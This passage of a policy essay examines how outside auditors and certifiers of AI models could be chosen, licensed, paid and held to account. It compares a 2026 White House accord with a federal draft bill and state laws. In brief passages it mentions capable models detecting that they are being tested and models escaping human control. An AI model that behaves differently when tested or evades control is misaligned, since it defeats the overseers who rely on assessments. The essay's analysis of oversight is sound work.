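### A shared list of accepted certifiers

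The root store, a list of trusted issuers that software checks automatically, would be the easiest part of the browser model to transfer. Large buyers could publish lists of the AI certifiers they accept, and hospitals could copy them, as many software makers copy Mozilla's list of roots. The buyers could remove a certifier for misconduct and set a date after which its new certificates no longer count. A hospital with a good reason to keep accepting a removed certifier could override the list, as companies can in Chrome.

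Such a list would have protected the hospital from Alder once somebody discovered that Alder was skipping audits. The list would not have helped anyone discover this, because AI certifiers have no equivalent of the public logs that exposed Symantec. It would also take effect only when a hospital bought or renewed a product, unless a cloud host or app store was willing to cut off a product already in use.

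The lists of accepted certifiers would still not show whether a particular chatbot is safe, just as root stores don't show whether a website is honest. Buyers could also misread the lists by taking "from an accepted certifier" to mean "approved by Microsoft".

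## Rules for assessors and their reports

A shared list of certifiers would help hospitals only if someone decided which certifiers belong on it and what their reports must contain. In 2026, American lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups proposed several sets of rules for this. Most cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so they would apply to the developer of the model inside Larkfield's chatbot but usually not to Larkfield.

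One set of rules is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord has four layers: internal controls on a company's models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

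The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives, has the most detailed rules. It would require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an assessor with a federal licence. The director of CAISI, the government centre that already tests some models, would issue the licences.

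### Who may assess

In the frontier AI safety accord, each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord doesn't ensure that the auditor is competent or that it has no stake in the result, though people who read that a company has had an "independent audit" may assume both.

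In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain from rules that favour established firms.

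Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then evaluates them. A rule against this would stop readers mistaking a consultant's review of its own work for an outside check. Competence is harder to define. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Licensing only accountants would shut out organisations such as METR. A licence that named the kinds of examination a firm may carry out, as accreditation does, would avoid this.

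Two states have begun to regulate assessors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has created a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A separate California law sets up working groups to write standards for assessors. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend a licensing system. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on the California measures and supports outside audits.

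A registry lets a buyer confirm that an auditor exists and find out who it is. Registration is weak evidence of competence unless the state also tests for it, so buyers could also read too much into the term "registered AI auditor".

Obernolte and Trahan's licence would be much harder to get. An applicant would have to submit its methods to CAISI and show its independence from the AI industry. The director would also have to find every part of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

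No assessor can currently promise that its methods ensure acceptable risk. METR wasn't confident that even Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk. A director who applied the licensing test strictly might license nobody, and one who applied it loosely would officially find that the assessor's methods ensure acceptable risk. It would be more accurate to license assessors as competent to carry out stated tests and report the results.

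### Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor has something to lose by reporting bad news if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year, although readers may also assume that an independent assessor does not. This is how assessors are usually captured, meaning that they come to serve the firms they examine.

Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors. The federal draft also has the developer hire the assessor, though from a list of licensed firms. CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and require assessors to disclose their funding. These rules could stop an assessor from owning shares in a developer or depending on its grants. But only developers would be paying for the audits, and an assessor that earns most of its revenue from two or three of them isn't fully independent of the industry.

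The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would pay fees into the scheme, so auditors would not have to please a client to win their next job.

Assignment would also stop developers from shopping around for a lenient assessor. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each assessor has an 80% chance of catching. An assigned assessor would miss it 20% of the time. If the developer could quietly consult five assessors and hire the most favourable one, and their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one would miss the flaw would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

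The federal draft contains no rule against developers shopping for assessors, although CAISI could add one. A cheaper alternative to a clearinghouse would be to require every report to name any assessor the developer had approached or dismissed since the previous report.

One weakness of the clearinghouse proposal is that its fees are opt-in. If joining is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. The best developers might join first and give the scheme a good reputation, as TRUSTe's early members may have done for its seal.

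The Federation of American Scientists supports its case by arguing that parents would not accept toys that only the manufacturer had certified as safe. European parents routinely accept them, because the CE mark on a toy is usually the manufacturer's own claim. The example works better as evidence that people don't know who certified a product, which is a good reason to require reports to name whoever chose and paid the assessor.

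### What the report must state

The accord and the federal draft differ most in what they require an assessor to disclose about scope. The table compares their wording on each of the five parts.

| Part of scope | White House accord, in its clause on auditors | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" | Whether the developer complies with the law and its own safety framework, and whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
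| Object | The company's controls; no list of models | The developer's framework, policies, monitoring and risk mitigation; the report must describe the audit's scope |
| Period | Not mentioned | "the time period covered" |
| Depth | Not mentioned | "the materials reviewed, and the methods used" |
| Conditions | Not mentioned | "Any material limitation on scope, access, or information available" to the assessor |

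The accord's property, that controls operate as intended, is narrower than it first appears, because a control can do this and still be inadequate. If a company intends its monitoring software to read 5% of its agents' conversations, and it does, an auditor could report that the control works even though 95% go unread. The draft also requires a judgement of whether the controls are good enough, which is much more useful to a buyer but much harder to make.

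The auditor examines the controls, but the signatories drew a broader conclusion about the technology itself. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they declared that the four layers together would give customers and the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended".

Press coverage can widen the claim further. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. In that list, an internal team monitors model safety, and the external auditor has no stated task. Someone who read only the title would think the auditors were doing the monitoring.

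The draft's rules on disclosure are much better. If a developer refused the assessor access to some records, the report would have to disclose this. The assessor's lead partner would also have to sign a statement that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a qualified firm without conflicts of interest. Readers would be less likely to mistake a brief review of documents for a thorough test, and would know whom to hold responsible.

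The draft's central phrase, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", means enough mitigation that "the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". A model with a real chance of causing a disaster could meet this definition if the assessor expected its benefits to be large enough. Many readers would instead take "acceptable" to mean that the risk is small.

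The draft's definition of "catastrophic" is also narrow. It covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model could give thousands of patients bad advice about rashes without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition, so an assessor could still give its developer a perfect report.

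The draft does not clearly require the report to say that medical advice was not assessed. An assessor must describe the limits on its ability to do the assigned job, but medical advice was never part of the job. Desai's advice would close this gap. She writes that executives choosing a vendor need to know which safeguards the assessors examined and what they excluded. A rule could require each report to address the most likely wrong inferences with statements such as "We did not assess the accuracy of medical advice."

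The draft also leaves out some conditions that can change the meaning of a result, such as whether the safeguards were on and whether the model showed signs of suspecting a test. A description of methods might mention these, but a brief one could omit both. CAISI could explicitly require reports to state them, since it will set the minimum requirements for audits.

The depth of an assessment is the hardest part of a report to summarize. The research institute AVERI has proposed four assurance levels for frontier audits, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. A buyer could compare two reports by their levels without reading hundreds of pages. But a level measures how thoroughly the assessor examined the model, not how safe the model is, and a company would be tempted to advertise a high level as a safety grade. The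 level should therefore appear only alongside the assessor's finding.

### What must be published

A good description of scope can't correct a relying party's misreading if only officials see it. Under the federal draft, the assessor sends its report to CAISI, and state attorneys general can also ask for it. The draft's rules on audits don't require anyone to publish the report or a summary, and they exempt the report from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records.

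The developer must publish its own report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and how far it used a third party. The public would learn from the developer that an outsider had been involved, but would not see what the outsider found. A-LIGN's advice to share the badge freely and the certificate only on request has much the same effect.

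A new Illinois law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers and, according to the Transparency Coalition, sets rules for publishing the results. This gives buyers a better chance of checking what a developer claims about an audit, although a published summary can still omit the audit's scope if the law doesn't require the summary to state it.

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret. A detailed account of how testers got round a model's safeguards would help criminals do the same, and a description of training methods would help competitors. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a company gains little trust by disclosing its weaknesses voluntarily, because nobody has verified the disclosure.

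But most facts about scope reveal none of this. An assessor can state that it tested version 5.0 between January and March with safeguards on, and that it did not see the training data, without teaching anyone how to attack the model. The draft already lets developers redact their published safety frameworks if they describe and justify the redactions. The same rule would work for audit reports.

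The assessor should write the public summary. The draft has the developer summarise the findings for CAISI, though the assessor must add a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. A developer's summary could be accurate and still leave out the most important findings, as Anthropic's public risk report left out the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring.

The draft prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or giving a false impression about catastrophic risk in the report published with each model, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The clause would not cover a press release or sales document that called the model "federally certified safe", even though buyers are more likely to read that than the report. General consumer law would still apply, as it did to TRUSTe. A simple extension of the clause would cover any public claim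 about the audit.

### When reassessment is due

Readers often treat an old assessment as current, and the accord does little to prevent this. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so some auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

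Illinois requires an audit every year, and the federal draft requires one every six months. Anthropic's autumn releases were ten weeks apart. At that pace, a developer could release five versions between Illinois audits and two or three between federal ones.

A fixed audit schedule is therefore inadequate on its own. The draft allows CAISI to order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial modification, and it requires the assessor to keep monitoring the developer between audits. But it does not automatically require a new audit before a developer releases a new model. A developer could truthfully state that it had passed its latest federal audit while selling a model that did not exist when the audit took place.

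A practical rule would require every public claim to name the versions the assessor examined and to mark any newer version "not yet assessed". Developers could then release a corrected version immediately, and buyers would know which versions had been assessed. Requiring a full audit of every version would be slower and might discourage developers from releasing safety fixes.

Even a recent assessment can go out of date without any change to the model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that people use systems in unexpected ways, and that many harms appear only in use. A hospital might start using an appointments chatbot to decide which patients to see first. The developer's tests before release would not have covered this, so reassessment should also depend on how buyers use the product.

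### How an assessment is corrected or withdrawn

The federal draft has unusually detailed rules for an assessment that turns out to be wrong:

1. The assessor decides, because of new information or a change to the model, that an earlier finding is "no longer valid".
2. It tells CAISI within seven days, and explains whether there is an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. Within another seven days, the developer tells CAISI how it will respond and includes the assessor's signed opinion of that response.
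4. Within 21 days of the assessor's report, the developer tells the assessor what it has actually done.

This is much faster than waiting for a yearly surveillance visit, but none of the four steps includes telling buyers. Larkfield could keep building products with the model, and the hospital could keep citing the original finding, while CAISI and the developer discussed why it no longer held.

Browsers can check whether a certificate authority has revoked a certificate without learning the full reason. A public register of AI assessments could also show whether each is current, suspended or withdrawn. California's registry lists auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. Adding the status of their reports would let purchasing software warn a hospital on the day an assessor withdrew a report.

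The draft may also discourage assessors from admitting mistakes. CAISI would have to revoke an assessor's licence if it found that models the assessor had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. An assessor that reported such a failure would be giving CAISI evidence for revoking its licence. Staying silent would also break the rules, but others might never find out. A better rule would penalise assessors for hiding errors or ignoring their own methods, and protect those that promptly correct honest mistakes.

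Other grounds for revocation are easier to defend, such as misleading CAISI, losing independence and using methods that new technology has made obsolete. The draft's section on audits does not state what happens when an assessor loses its licence to the reports it has already issued. Buyers would need to know whether to ignore those reports at once or keep using them until another assessor has checked the work.

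The system would also expire three years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed it. The first audits would be due after one year, which leaves time for about five rounds. Developers could keep advertising the results after the system expired, and nobody would be obliged to correct them. An expiry date on every public claim would help with this too.

### Cost and immature tests

Outside assessment could be too expensive for small developers. Desai warns that the market will have gaps if smaller firms can't afford to take part, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. The federal draft's revenue threshold protects small firms, and the accord covers only six large companies. These limits make sense for catastrophic risks, which mostly depend on the most powerful models, but they don't help a hospital that wants to know about a small company's chatbot.

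Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification could help careful small firms, because buyers can't distinguish them from careless rivals. They apply George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't recognise quality won't pay extra for it, so sellers have little reason to provide it. In a survey they cite of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good.

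The survey is small and records only opinions about profits. Still, it suggests that some investors would use a reliable certificate if they had one. A certificate that careless firms could get as easily as careful ones would only add costs.

A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to test AI systems well enough. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

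Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that benchmark tests may systematically underestimate the risk from the systems that most need scrutiny, partly because capable models can detect a test. But they think certification is feasible if it examines the whole system in use, including the people and safeguards around the model, and verifies its effects over time. They point out that certification arose in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and food safety, where outsiders also found it hard to verify quality for themselves.

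This is a reasonable answer for many ordinary products. A hospital could have doctors review a sample of Larkfield's real conversations every month and count the dangerous mistakes. It could do this without understanding how the model works, and the model would be less likely to detect a test. But buyers of a new product would have to wait for results, and nobody can wait to see whether a catastrophe happens. Assessors of frontier models will have to rely on imperfect tests for some time.

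Immature tests are a good reason to limit what an assessor may conclude, but a weaker reason to have no assessors. An outsider can already confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, or find that the developer's monitoring misses some of its systems. The rules should let assessors report "unable to determine" and should not treat that result as a pass.

### The state's name on an assessment

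An official scheme could make over-reading worse. People may take "licensed" to mean that the government has approved the product, when it has approved only the assessor. Wischnewski and colleagues' study suggests that seals mainly sway people who trust the issuer. If so, a government's name could reassure many people who would ignore a company's badge.

Suppose the developer of the model underlying Larkfield's chatbot passes an audit under the federal draft. Larkfield could truthfully tell hospitals that its chatbot runs on "a federally audited model". But the audit would have concerned bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and nobody audited the chatbot itself. A hospital that took the claim as evidence about the chatbot's medical advice would be wrong about both the property and the object assessed.

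A narrow official audit can also take the place of something better. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Job applicants who hear about the required audits may still assume that the tools are fair.

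The federal draft would also protect assessors. People harmed in a catastrophe generally could not sue an assessor that held a licence at the time of its audit. The exception would be death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for some protection is that few firms would agree to assess a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But licensed assessors would not be liable for a catastrophe if their work was careless without being wilful misconduct, and a reader might expect a federal licence to mean more accountability.

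Supporters of outside audits often use accounting as a model. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors stake their reputations on their work, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. That incentive would remain under the draft's immunity, but it works only if the public can learn about bad audits. With reports exempt from disclosure, a careless assessor might keep its good reputation for years.

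The best argument for an official scheme is that companies already make broad claims about private audits, and a government can forbid them. CAISI could make it a condition of every audit that developers use only approved wording, such as:

> In March 2027, a licensed assessor examined how this company manages certain catastrophic risks from model version 5.0. Neither the assessor nor the government has approved the model as safe for any particular use.

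The same condition should apply to companies such as Larkfield that build on the model, because those are the companies hospitals deal with. It should also apply to assessors. A licensed assessor that lends its name to a client's announcement, as Schellman did with IBM's, should have to check the rest of the text.
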